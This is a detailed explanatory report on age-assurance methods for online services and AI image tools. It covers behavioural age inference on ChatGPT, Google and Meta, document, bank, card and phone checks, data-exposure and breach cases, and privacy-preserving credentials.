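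The law would probably rule out setting different age thresholds for different groups. Women aged 25 to 27, for example, would have to show a document when men of the same age did not. In Britain, treating users differently because of their sex or race is direct discrimination, and the Equality Act 2010 generally doesn't let a service justify this with statistics, however accurate. EU law is similar on sex. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use risk data to charge men and women different premiums.

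A single challenge age can also put one group at a disadvantage, but a service has a better legal defence for it if it is a proportionate way to protect children. The simplest solution is to base it on the group with the worst results, which would mean at least 28 with Regula's algorithm. Men in their mid-twenties would then have to take a second check that the boys' results alone would not justify, but the service wouldn't need to know anyone's sex or origin.

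## How reliable is age inferred from a user's behaviour?

Age inference seems to miss many minors, but nobody outside the companies using it can say how many, because no independent error rates appear to exist for any of the large systems. According to a press report, OpenAI's system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. In July 2026 Ofcom found signs that some social media services had failed to detect many of the children using them. Inference also can't check someone on a first visit, which rules it out for most nudification services but not for assistants such as ChatGPT. Nearly all of this evidence comes from social media and text chats, not from image tools or pornography sites.

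### From activity to an age

Age inference starts with *signals*, the traces a user leaves on a service. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked six organisations about the method in 2025, and four said they used it. According to the ICO's *What we've learned about profiling for age assurance*, their models draw on location, searches, viewing history and friends. Some also scan text and audio for statements such as "I am 10 today!"

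The company then needs *labels*, meaning the true ages of some users, to teach the software which signals go with which ages. Some platforms get them from outside sources such as credit reference agencies. These agencies mainly hold records on adults, so labels for minors have to come from elsewhere, such as birth dates that teenagers gave honestly. A model trained on honest teenagers may be worse at finding those who lied about their age, even though that is its purpose.

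The trained model gives each account a *score*, roughly the probability that its user is a minor. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor, so the odds are 1 to 9. If asking about homework on weekday afternoons is eight times as common among minors as among adults, an account with that habit has odds of 8 to 9, or a 47% chance of belonging to a minor. If the account is also new, and new accounts are twice as common among minors, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. Real signals overlap, so a model can't just multiply the odds by each ratio, but it combines the signals in a similar way.

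Next, the company chooses a *cut-off*. The account in this example gets the version for minors if the cut-off is 50%, and the adult version if it is 80%. A lower cut-off catches more minors but also mistakes more adults for minors, much as a higher challenge age does for face scans.

The company also needs a default for accounts the model is unsure about. Most of the platforms that answered the ICO use the age the user declared, while one treats the user as under 18. Using the declared age defeats much of the purpose of inferring age, because it accepts a minor who gave a false birth date whenever the model can't decide.

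Users who dispute the inferred age can take a stronger check, usually a face scan or an identity document. Minors whom the model takes for adults have no reason to do this, so a company learns from appeals about adults it misjudged as minors, but almost nothing about the minors it missed.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI published its first plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and admitted that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It promised to use the under-18 version of ChatGPT whenever it was not confident about someone's age. The rollout began in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (updated November 2026), also mentions the general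 topics a user talks about.

An age prediction can override the birth date on an account. The prediction can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may suddenly lose it. Since August 2026, OpenAI has moved an account to ChatGPT for Teens if its model predicts that the user is a minor. Users who give their age as 13 to 17 get the same version (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). It is the ordinary app with settings that reduce graphic violence, sexual and romantic role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI shows no ads to these accounts. Teenagers can still make images, although a reminder appears before some uploads.

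Age prediction currently does little to control who can make sexual images with ChatGPT. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" that would have allowed erotic text but not, at launch, erotic images. It postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. If OpenAI allows erotic images for adults, the accuracy of its age model will matter much more.

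If a new prediction moves an adult to the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an identity-checking company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona tells OpenAI the user's date of birth or estimated age, and OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. In January, OpenAI promised that misjudged users would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. By November, it no longer offered verification to every account, but it still offered it to adults whom an updated prediction had moved to the teen version.

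The appeal can also undo a correct prediction. Suppose the model wrongly classifies 12% of 17-year-olds as adults, and all the others appeal with a selfie. If the face scan accepts 2% of those who appeal, as the best algorithms do with a challenge age of 25, about 14% of all 17-year-olds get the adult version. If it accepts 44%, as in the earlier example with no challenge age, 51% get it. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the pass mark for the selfie.

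### ChatGPT's errors

The 12% figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarised in March 2026. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so 12% would mean roughly 12 million of them got the adult version. The figure is for an earlier stage of the system, which OpenAI may have improved since.

It is also unclear which minors the figure covers. A user's stated age is one of the signals, so a teenager who gave a true birth date is easy to classify. If 80% of minors gave their true age and the system recognised all of them, missing 12% of minors overall would mean missing 60% of those who lied (12 ÷ 20). To show that its inference works, a company should therefore publish the error rate for minors who registered as adults.

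The only independent test of such accounts suggests that this rate is high. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published after OpenAI launched the teen version, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

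In some replies, ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13. The chatbots in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* also recognised children without acting on it, but those sessions were logged out, whereas here OpenAI had an account, a week of activity and a direct statement of age.

These results would be unlikely if the system missed only 12% of such users. Even if there were only three accounts, it would miss all three less than 0.2% of the time (0.12³), assuming the errors were independent. They probably were not, because the testers all used similar material. A week may also be too short for OpenAI's model, which uses the age of an account and patterns over time. It might have moved the accounts off the adult version after a month, but a 13-year-old would still have had that version for weeks, despite OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt.

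The protections worked better once an account was in the correct age group. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play on accounts that testers had registered as teenagers' accounts. Common Sense Media did not test image generation, and all its accounts were in the San Francisco area.

Errors that classify adults as minors are even less well documented. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom OpenAI had put in the teen version. Some resented having to give up more personal information to get out. These complaints show that the error happens, but they don't measure how often.

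Even a low rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has far more adult users than minors. The next table assumes one billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and a model that finds 88% of the minors. The false negative rates are invented.

| Adults wrongly judged to be minors | Number of adults affected | Share of accounts judged to be minors' that really are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
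| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

Engineers call the last column *precision* and the 88% figure *recall*. Platforms told the ICO that they use both measures, but didn't disclose their results or target thresholds. Either measure can mislead when quoted alone. A company could advertise a recall of 88% while half the people in its teen version were adults, or a precision of 91% while missing most minors.

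### Google and Meta

Google's model uses signals such as a person's searches and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched, according to Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*. On YouTube it can override the birth date on the account, and people it judges to be under 18 can't watch age-restricted videos. Google's *Understanding YouTube’s Age Assurance Protections* lists the United States, Britain, Australia, Brazil and the European Economic Area among the places where this applies. As with ChatGPT, adults wrongly judged to be under 18 can verify their age.

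Google's most relevant measure for image tools is to block adult-only apps in its app store for American users it recognises as minors. The store has a history for these users even if they have never opened a given app. But the block doesn't cover nudifying apps rated suitable for minors.

PPC Land's *Meta's AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure* describes two separate Meta systems. One looks for children under 13, who are not allowed on Instagram or Facebook. The other looks for teenagers who registered with an adult's birth date and moves them to the more restricted Teen Accounts. By May 2026 this second system had moved millions of accounts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and Meta was extending it to Instagram users in the EU and Brazil.

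Meta also announced that software would look for signs of age, including height and bone structure, in photos and videos people had already posted. The company explained in a correction to its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) that the software looks for general visual patterns and does not identify anyone. The software could still misjudge a user's age, since a mother's account may be full of photos of her children.

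Meta published no accuracy figures with its announcement, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) points out. The millions of accounts it moved don't show that the checks are accurate, because some could belong to adults and many more teenagers could remain undetected.

### Ofcom's comparison

Ofcom can't look inside these models either, so it checked their results indirectly. It asked four social media services that rely on inference how many users they applied their child protections to. It then used several sources to estimate how many children used each service, and compared the two figures. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates.

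If Ofcom's estimate is right, a shortfall shows the smallest number of children a service could have missed:

children missed ≥ children using the service − users treated as children

Comparing the number of children who use a service with the number of users it treats as children understates how many children it misses whenever it mistakes adults for children. Suppose a million children use a service and it treats 700,000 users as children. It has missed at least 300,000 children, and if 100,000 of those 700,000 users are adults, it has missed 400,000. A service that treated a million users as children would appear to have missed none, even if 300,000 of those users were adults and it had missed 300,000 children.

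However, Ofcom's estimates include children who use a service without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts, which could explain at least part of the gap. Two of the four services also told Ofcom that they hide sensitive and harmful content from all logged-out users, so a child they had not counted might still be protected. Ofcom did not publish the size of the gaps or name the services, so it is impossible to judge how much this caveat matters.

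Ofcom says that some services "may have failed to detect a significant proportion of child users", which reinforces its doubts about inferring age from behaviour. The services' data mostly ran to November 2025, so their models may have changed since. In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok that focuses on TikTok's use of inference, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*.

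### Why inference can't guard a first visit

A model can't infer a user's age from behaviour until the user has been active on the service. Among the platforms the ICO contacted, the fastest model for tailoring what users see took at least 4.2 days to assign an age, and some models had no maximum time. People who don't use the service much wait longer on some platforms, while on others they get a result just as quickly but with lower confidence.

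Ofcom therefore rules out inference for pornography services, which must keep children out from the start. The same reasoning applies to nudification services, which often ask for an account late, if at all, and offer the first few images free. A teenager could upload a classmate's photograph, get a fake nude within minutes and might never return to the site, while even the fastest of those models would need about 100 hours to reach a result.

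Services could close this gap by treating every new user as a minor until the model classifies them as an adult. Ofcom expects this of social media services that rely on inference, even for users who have declared that they are adults. The ICO found that most platforms fall back on declared age, which falls short of this. An assistant or a general picture editor could follow Ofcom's approach fairly easily, because it can offer new users its ordinary version while it collects their history. A dedicated adult generator has no such version, so it would have to turn new users away and would never collect the history it needs to let them in.

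Even on an assistant, a teenager whom the model has identified can open another account with a false birth date. The new account has no history, so the model can't infer the user's age until there is enough activity. If the service trusts the stated age in the meantime, the teenager gets the adult version back at once.

### Estimating age from an email address

Email-based age estimation can work on a user's first visit because it uses history that already exists elsewhere. The user enters an email address, and a specialist company looks up where else it has been used. An address with a long record at a bank or an energy supplier probably belongs to an adult. The check doesn't require a face scan or a document.

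The email check is on Ofcom's list, and about seven of the 32 pornography, social media and dating services in its July 2026 review offered it. The check classed 56% of the users who completed it as adults, compared with 58% for face scans and 73% for photo identity documents. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because different people choose different methods. A teenager without a passport, for example, might try the email check first. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 44% were minors and how many were adults whose email address had too little history.

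There appears to be no independent error rate for email checks either. They would probably fail to recognise an adult who opened a new address for privacy, because that address has no history, or a 19-year-old who lives with parents and has never paid an energy bill. A minor could enter a parent's address, so the service at least needs to send a confirmation message to it. A child who shares a computer with the parent could still open that message.

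### Which groups does inference misjudge?

There are no public figures on this. When the ICO asked platforms about fairness, they said that they regularly train and test their models on data from their existing users, who are diverse, but they gave no error rates by sex, ethnicity, disability or language. As with face scans, a good average could hide a high error rate for a small group.

Some adults' behaviour might resemble a teenager's. A teacher may spend every afternoon asking about eighth-grade mathematics, and an adult at evening classes may be preparing for a school exam. People with learning disabilities, or those writing in a second language, might use simpler sentences. But a 16-year-old who has a job and looks after younger siblings may ask the same kinds of questions as a 30-year-old. If a family shares an account, its history combines the activity of people of different ages.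 These are only plausible guesses, but a company could test each of them.

Outsiders can't run such tests as NIST does for face scans, because each inference model works on the data of its own service. The company would have to draw accounts at random, pay their users to prove their age and compare the results with the model's predictions. Random selection matters because people who appeal are mostly misjudged adults. To measure an error rate of about 12% to within two percentage points, it would need roughly 1,000 minors in each group:

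1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,014

That is a small study for a company with a billion users, and a regulator could reasonably demand it. Companies may not want to do it voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, shows advertisements to some adults but not to users of its teen version, so it can lose revenue each time it identifies a minor.

### The privacy cost

Inference uses data the company already has and asks the user for nothing, which can make it seem like the most private kind of age check. Social media services gave Ofcom privacy as one reason for choosing it. But unlike a document check, which can happen once, inference continues for as long as the model keeps updating its prediction. It also covers every user, including adults who have never tried to see anything restricted. On social media, the analysis can extend to friends and other people the user interacts with, who may not know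 that their data helps infer someone else's age.

The data can be more revealing than a birth date. People discuss their health, relationships and sexuality with chatbots, and even the general topics of those conversations can be sensitive. ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from predicting their age by verifying with Persona, if their account has that option, but they then have to provide a selfie or an identity document. They can also email OpenAI an objection.

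Under British data protection law, a company that profiles users to infer their age generally has to show that the profiling is necessary, unless it relies on consent. It fails that test if a less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The ICO accepts inference as a way to find children under 13 who have got past a robust check, provided the company can show that its model works, but not as a way to make up for a weak check such as self-declaration. With a weak check, the service would be profiling children who should never have been there, and they could come to harm before the model had estimated their ages.

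In a joint statement with Ofcom in March 2026, the ICO went further and said that current profiling methods are not effective enough, according to Inside Privacy's *Ofcom and ICO issue joint statement on age assurance*. The ICO's detailed guidance concerns a minimum age of 13, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to an adult image generator. If such a service asked visitors to click "I am over 18" and then monitored their behaviour for signs that they were children, it would collect data on minors and show them pornography before it identified them.

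## How do document, bank and phone checks work, and what data do age checks expose?

An identity document, bank account, credit card or phone contract can show that its holder is an adult, but many checks don't confirm that the user is the holder. The checks also expose different amounts of data. A photograph of a driving licence reveals a name, a face and often a home address, while a bank can confirm that a customer is over 18 without passing on their name. In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Nearly all the evidence comes from pornography sites and social media. A leak from an image tool could be worse, because it could link someone's identity to the pictures they requested and the photographs they uploaded.

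### Checking a document

In photo-ID matching, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then their own face. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the two faces. Some companies also use human reviewers, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

The birth date on a genuine document is almost always right, but only a comparison of the user's face with the photo links the document to the user. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) examined the checks sold by Yoti and found that each website decides whether to require that comparison. Without it, a minor may need only a picture of an adult's licence.

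Forgeries are the other weakness, because the holograms and tiny print that help a shop assistant holding the card are hard to judge from a photograph. Rescorla and colleagues note that the US Department of Homeland Security recommends a false acceptance rate of 10% for remote document checks, which suggests it is hard to do much better. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 9% of American adults had no valid driver's licence.

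### Asking a bank, card issuer or phone company

Other checks rely on an organisation that already knows the user. With *open banking*, the user chooses their bank, logs in on its website and allows it to confirm that they are over 18. This proves that the user can log in to an adult's account. Few parents would share that access with a child, though a child could use a password saved on a family computer.

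The main weakness of open banking is that some adults can't use it. In 2023, 4.2% of American households had no bank account, and the share was between 9.5% and 12.2% among Black, Hispanic and Native American households. Rescorla and colleagues also warn that people who get used to logging in to their bank from other websites are easier to trick with a fake login page.

In a *credit card check*, the user enters the card details and the checking company asks the issuer to authorise a small payment, which it then cancels or refunds. When Minocha and colleagues tried this with Yoti, the 30-pence payment never appeared in their list of transactions, but the bank sent an alert naming "YOTI LTD". A spouse who shares the card could also receive such an alert.

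A credit card check shows that the user knows the details of a valid card. In Britain only adults can hold a credit card, but about a third of adults don't have one. In the United States a parent can add a child to their account, so a valid card is weak evidence of age. The main problem in both countries is that children can borrow an adult's card. According to Ofcom, some pornography services reject debit cards and make the cardholder confirm the payment with the bank, which should stop a child who has only copied the card number.

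*Mobile-operator checks* rely on British phone networks blocking adult websites by default until the customer proves that they are 18. The checking company texts a code to the user's number and, once the user has entered it, asks the network whether that number belongs to a proven adult. This shows that the user can read messages sent to an adult's phone, so a child could pass by borrowing the phone for a minute or by having a contract that a parent took out and unblocked. Adults who never asked their network to lift the block will fail.

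### What the pass rates measure

The table shows the share of users each check classed as adults in the second half of 2025 at the 32 services in Ofcom's July 2026 review. The number of services is calculated from Ofcom's percentages.

| Check | Services offering it | Users classed as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Open banking | 2 | 96% |
| Photo-ID matching | 27 | 73% |
| Facial age estimation | 29 | 58% |
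| Email-based estimation | 7 | 56% |
| Digital identity services | 12 | 51% |
| Mobile-operator check | 3 | 44% |
| Credit card check | 11 | 40% |

As with the email check, these are not accuracy figures, because each pass rate mixes adults and minors:

pass rate = share of adults × chance that an adult passes + share of minors × chance that a minor passes

Two face scans can have the same pass rate even if one is much better at recognising adults and the share of minors among its users is more than three times as high. Suppose both scans accept 2% of minors. If 90% of the first scan's users are adults and it accepts 64% of them, its pass rate is 58%. The second scan has the same pass rate if 65% of its users are adults and it accepts 88% of them.

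Open banking probably has a high pass rate because few minors would choose it, knowing that their bank has their real birth date. Many of the people who fail a mobile-operator check may be adults who haven't removed the default block. A failed face scan often isn't final, and Ofcom could not tell how many of those users then passed another check. The pass rates also exclude people who gave up halfway.

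Pass rates also varied widely between services of the same kind, from 44% to 96% among the pornography services. A service could use a sudden change in its own pass rate as a warning that something has gone wrong, but comparing pass rates between methods is of little use for judging which method is best at keeping minors out.

### Who receives the data

Eighteen of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample relied entirely on outside companies to check age. The site sends the user to the company, which checks the user's age and returns the result. With Yoti, the site can choose to receive the user's age in years or only a pass or fail.

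The next table combines the accounts by Rescorla and colleagues and Minocha and colleagues of what each check exposes.

| Check | What the checking company receives | Who else learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-ID matching | Name, birth date, document number, often an address, and usually a selfie | Agencies and companies that validate documents |
| Credit card | Card number, expiry date, security code and often a postcode | The payment processor and the card issuer |
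| Open banking | Confirmation of age, and which bank the person uses | The bank learns that its customer is taking an age check |
| Mobile operator | Phone number and confirmation of age | The operator learns the same about its customer |
| Facial estimation on a server | Face image and details of the device | Any cloud company that processes the image |
| Facial estimation on the device | Only the result | Nobody needs to |

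Facial age estimation looks the same to the user whether it runs on their phone or on a company's server. A server check sends the picture to the company, which the user has to trust to delete it, while a device check keeps the picture on the phone. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process faces only on the device and receive the result, the time and the method. Yoti's software finds and centres the face on the user's device, but then sends the picture to Yoti's servers to estimate the age.

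When an outside company checks a user's age, the site doesn't learn the user's identity. But the company usually learns which site sent the user, and Rescorla and colleagues point out that nothing technical stops the two from matching their records. Cryptographic credentials are meant to make such matching impossible, but few services use them yet.

Minocha and colleagues traced where data went during age checks by Yoti, which they found on more than 60% of the sites with a detectable age check in American states that require one. A face scan sent Yoti the device's approximate memory, processor type and operating-system version. Together with the internet address, this is probably enough to recognise the device again. Two outside companies that look up internet addresses could also tell that somebody at that address was starting a Yoti check. In the credit card check, the payment company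 Stripe learned which site the user wanted to visit. Yoti says it has fixed this, according to the researchers' summary, Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, but they had not confirmed the fix.

Yoti disputes the study. Its chief executive, Robin Tombs, called the allegation that it sends facial images to any third party "wholly false", Biometric Update reports. The company asked for a retraction, and Biometric Update's *Yoti presses universities for evidence, weighs legal action over age assurance paper* describes a second letter to the researchers' universities. The study's measurements don't contradict Tombs on selfies for age estimation, because they show the pictures going to Yoti. The only face photographs in the list of declared transfers go to Yoti India, where staff review some document checks by hand. The findings about internet addresses and card payments don't depend on who receives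 the selfies.

From August 2025, AgeGO checked ages for three large pornography sites in France. AI Forensics' *Technical Report* found that AgeGO streamed users' webcam video directly to Amazon's servers and made people give an email address after the check. According to Biometric Update, AgeGO also collected the web address of the video each person was trying to watch, although it advertised "double anonymity", which should have hidden that information.

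### How long companies keep it

Of the 32 services that answered Ofcom, 21 said they kept either no personal data from age checks or as little as possible. One pornography service said the company that provided its face scans held facial images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service had cut its limit for keeping photographs from seven days to three. Another generally kept data for 72 hours and never longer than 30 days.

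The retention period determines how much a thief can find at any one time:

records held = checks per day × days kept

A service with 10,000 checks a day would hold about 400 records if it deleted each one after an hour, 30,000 after 72 hours and 300,000 after 30 days. Quick deletion helps less against an intruder who stays unnoticed, because they can copy each new record as it arrives.

One company can also have several retention periods. Yoti says it deletes the data from most checks immediately, but keeps documents from unfinished checks for 25 hours and may process those sent for manual review for up to 28 days. It stores the result and time of each check, without the picture, for up to six months. The services' answers to Ofcom deserve some trust because Ofcom used its legal powers to demand them, but users cannot confirm that a company has deleted its copy of their passport.

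Most American state age-check laws require companies to delete identifying data after the check, but Virginia's does not. Tennessee requires companies to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" records, and sites there must check users again after 60 minutes.

### Leaks

The Discord leak came from the appeals process. Users who disputed an age decision could send a photograph of their ID, and staff at 5CA, a customer-service contractor, reviewed it. Hackers broke into the contractor's systems and demanded a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that about 70,000 users may have had ID photographs exposed. The hackers may also have obtained names, email addresses, messages to customer service and the last four digits of payment cards.

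The hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photographs, while Discord estimated that 70,000 users had IDs exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The difference between counting photographs and counting users can hardly explain such a large gap. The hackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Discord had a reason to keep its estimate low.

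A service can choose a careful checking company and still lose documents through its help desk. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom that the breached help-desk system was never designed for sensitive data. Ofcom wants more services to offer appeals, which are the only remedy for some adults who are wrongly refused, but every appeal decided by looking at a passport creates another copy of it. The deletion rules for the main check therefore need to cover appeals too.

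Rescorla and colleagues report that in 2025 hackers leaked driver's licences and selfies collected by Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date. Driver's licences collected by a rival app, TeaOnHer, also leaked that year.

### Which checks people accept

When people have a choice, most avoid showing a document. Face scans made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography services that Ofcom studied, though this partly reflects how many services offered them. At one provider that offered five methods but no face scan, users chose the email check 55% of the time and the mobile-operator check 24%. In Ofcom's survey of people who watch or used to watch pornography online, eight in ten said they would be uncomfortable using a credit card to prove their age.

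An experiment with a mock gambling site also suggests that ID checks drive people away. In *Measuring User Responses to Age Verification Architectures*, 99 Americans believed they were testing how easy the site was to use. Of those who only had to tick a box, 95.2% finished, but up to 60.5% left when the site asked for a government ID. The exact figures are unreliable because the researchers divided a small sample between six versions of the site. The participants also had little reason to enter a fake casino, and people who want to use a real service may be more willing to show ID.

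Ofcom also surveyed people who had given up online pornography because of concerns about proving their age. Among them, 76% did not want to share personal information with pornography sites and 71% did not trust the checking companies. These answers help explain why people refuse age checks, but they can't be used to estimate how many refuse, because Ofcom put the question only to people who had already been put off.

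Young adults have the least choice, because a face scan with a high challenge age sends most of them to a further check, which may require a document.

### The civil-liberties objection and the regulators' reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposes all age-check mandates. In its *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide*, EFF argues that a site can't keep minors out without checking every adult, which ties people's names and faces to lawful things they read and watch. Losing anonymity is especially dangerous for some people, such as survivors of abuse and undocumented migrants. EFF considers data breaches inevitable and wants Congress to pass a general privacy law instead of mandating age checks.

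The British regulators Ofcom and the ICO say that services must obey both online safety law and data protection law, and should not trade one off against the other. A service can't use privacy to excuse a weak age check, or child safety to excuse careless handling of passports. Its age check method must be necessary and proportionate to the risk, and the method's risks to people's rights must not outweigh its benefits.

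A face scan on the user's own device need not send a picture to anyone, and a bank can confirm an age without giving a name, so EFF overstates its case when it says that "every method out there collects your sensitive, personal information". The regulators' reply is incomplete because it covers what companies must do, while EFF is concerned about what happens when they don't, and a fine after a leak can't make a passport private again. AgeGO advertised anonymity but collected the web address of each video, and outside researchers discovered this only by inspecting its traffic.

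### Why image tools are a special case

Whereas a pornography site's records show which videos a user opened, an image generator's may contain sexual requests in the user's own words and photographs of people they know. If hackers matched those records to a driving licence, they could blackmail the user. A leak would also harm the people in the photographs, who may not know the pictures exist.

To limit this risk, the tool should receive only a pass or fail, and the checking company should not learn what the user was trying to make. AgeGO's practice would be even more intrusive on an image tool, where a page's address might lead directly to a generated picture.

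Less anonymity might help the police find out who made a fake nude, but an age check that protects privacy well is of little use for this. If the checking company deletes the document within an hour and tells the tool's operator only that the user is over 18, it has no name to give the police. To help victims, the operator would need to keep its own records of accounts and uploads, with strict limits on who can see them.

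Showing an identity document to a nudification service is especially risky because many of these services have hidden owners. A reputable checking company could keep the user's identity from the operator, but the operator could instead run its own check, real or fake, and keep all the data users submit. Those users would be easy to blackmail and unlikely to complain, since many may have broken the law by making the images.

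Even a selfie is risky to give to a nudification service. Rescorla and colleagues warn that someone could later use photographs from age checks to make deepfakes or fake nudes, and such a service already has the software to do it. A 15-year-old who failed a face scan on such a site would still have given an anonymous operator a picture of their face. Data protection law offers little practical protection against an operator the authorities can't identify.

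## Can people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are?

A phone can now prove to a website that its owner is an adult without revealing a name, face or birth date, and whoever issued the proof can't find out which site requested it. The EU is piloting an app that works this way, but most sites still use checks that require users to trust a company. This privacy also makes it hard to notice when one adult lends a proof to many minors. The evidence comes from technical documents, digital wallets and pornography sites, not from AI image generators.

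### The privacy goals

A private age check has three goals:

- The site learns that the user is over 18 and nothing else.
- The *issuer*, meaning the organisation that established the user's age, doesn't learn which site the user visited.
- Nobody can link two visits by the same person.

The last goal has a weak form and a strong one, which *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* calls verifier unlinkability and issuer unlinkability. Verifier unlinkability means that two sites that compare records can't tell that they checked the same person. Issuer unlinkability means that this holds even if the issuer helps them. The strong form matters because the issuer usually knows the user's name. The issuer is also often a government body, and Rescorla and colleagues point out that a government could obtain a site's records and match them with its own.

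| Design | Site learns only "over 18" | Issuer doesn't learn the site | Sites can't link visits | Sites and issuer together can't link visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from a checking company | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Double anonymity | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not guaranteed |
| One signed credential, shown repeatedly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Batch of single-use credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
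| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that everyone follows the rules of the design. It also ignores other traces, such as the user's network address.

### France's double-anonymity rule

An age-checking company that sends a site only a pass or a fail may still know who the user is and which site they are visiting. France tries to prevent this by requiring pornography sites to offer at least one check with "double anonymity". The site must not learn the user's identity, and the company that proves the user's age must not learn which site requested the proof. *Age Assurance v2.0* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, calls this a double-blind architecture.

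A site would normally send the user's browser straight to the age-checking company, so the company learns which site the user came from. To hide the site's name, the user can get a proof from the company first and then take it to the site, or an intermediary can pass messages between the two, though it may see both sides of the exchange.

AgeGO advertised double anonymity but collected the address of each video. After AI Forensics exposed this in September 2025, AgeGO stopped collecting the video's address but continued to collect the website's, which double anonymity should hide. Euronews (2025) reported that AgeGO also sent users' network addresses to Amazon.

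Double anonymity only says who may know what, so users have to trust companies to comply. Cryptography can replace much of that trust.

### Signed credentials

A digital credential, such as a driving licence on a phone, is a list of facts with the issuer's *digital signature*. The issuer creates the signature with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Changing a single character of the credential makes the signature invalid.

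With *selective disclosure*, the user can reveal one fact and keep the others hidden. The issuer doesn't sign the facts themselves but a list of *hashes*, which are short codes computed from the facts and practically impossible to reverse:

hash = H(fact, random number)

To prove adulthood, the phone sends the signed list of hashes, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number that belongs to it. The site hashes the fact and the number together and checks that the result is on the list. It can't learn the person's other details from the remaining hashes. If the hashes were made without random numbers, a site could find the birth date by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, which a computer can do almost instantly.

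This meets the first two goals, but the signed list is the same every time, so it identifies the user. Rescorla and colleagues give the example of someone who uses one credential at an adult site and at an airport. The adult site receives "over 18" and the airport receives a name, but both receive the same signature. If they compare records, the adult site learns the name too.

The usual remedy is to issue each user many credentials that state the same fact but have different random numbers, keys and signatures, and to use each only once. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, a list of possible attacks on the EU's age-verification app, recommends batches of 30 credentials that last at most three months. All credentials in a batch also carry the same standardised dates, because a timestamp precise to the second could identify the user as reliably as a signature.

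Thirty credentials over three months allow one check every three days. The EU's guidelines advise a check at each visit, so someone who visits an adult site daily would need a new batch every month. Rescorla and colleagues note that the issuer can infer from frequent requests for new batches that a person may be visiting age-restricted sites. Apple's system also uses batches, and a phone that runs out and can't reach the issuer may reuse an old credential, which makes the visits where it is used linkable.

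Batches do not stop an issuer and a site from working together to identify a user, because the issuer created every signature and may have kept a record of who received it. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, therefore argues that batches alone should not be called privacy-preserving. This criticism is right about governments but too harsh about tracking by sites, which batches do prevent.

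### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An identification method that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows the principle. Suppose a user has a secret number, 7, and has published 2⁷ = 13, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The user can prove knowledge of the secret like this:

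1. The user picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The site replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The user answers 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which counts as 3 because powers of 2 repeat after every 11 steps in this arithmetic.
4. The site checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8, so it accepts.

The random 4 hides the 7 in the answer. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, so the site would catch them 10 times out of 11. Real systems use numbers so large that no one can feasibly guess the challenge or work out the secret.

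In this example the published 13 still identifies the user. An age proof hides such values too, and proves a longer statement: "I have a credential that an approved issuer signed, it says I am over 18, and this phone holds its key." The phone turns the checks a site would normally make into a long series of calculations, called a *circuit*, and proves that they all give the right result for a credential it keeps to itself. If the credential contains a birth date, the circuit also includes a comparison:

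birth date ≤ today's date − 18 years

The site sees neither the date nor the signature, so the issuer has nothing to match with its own records.

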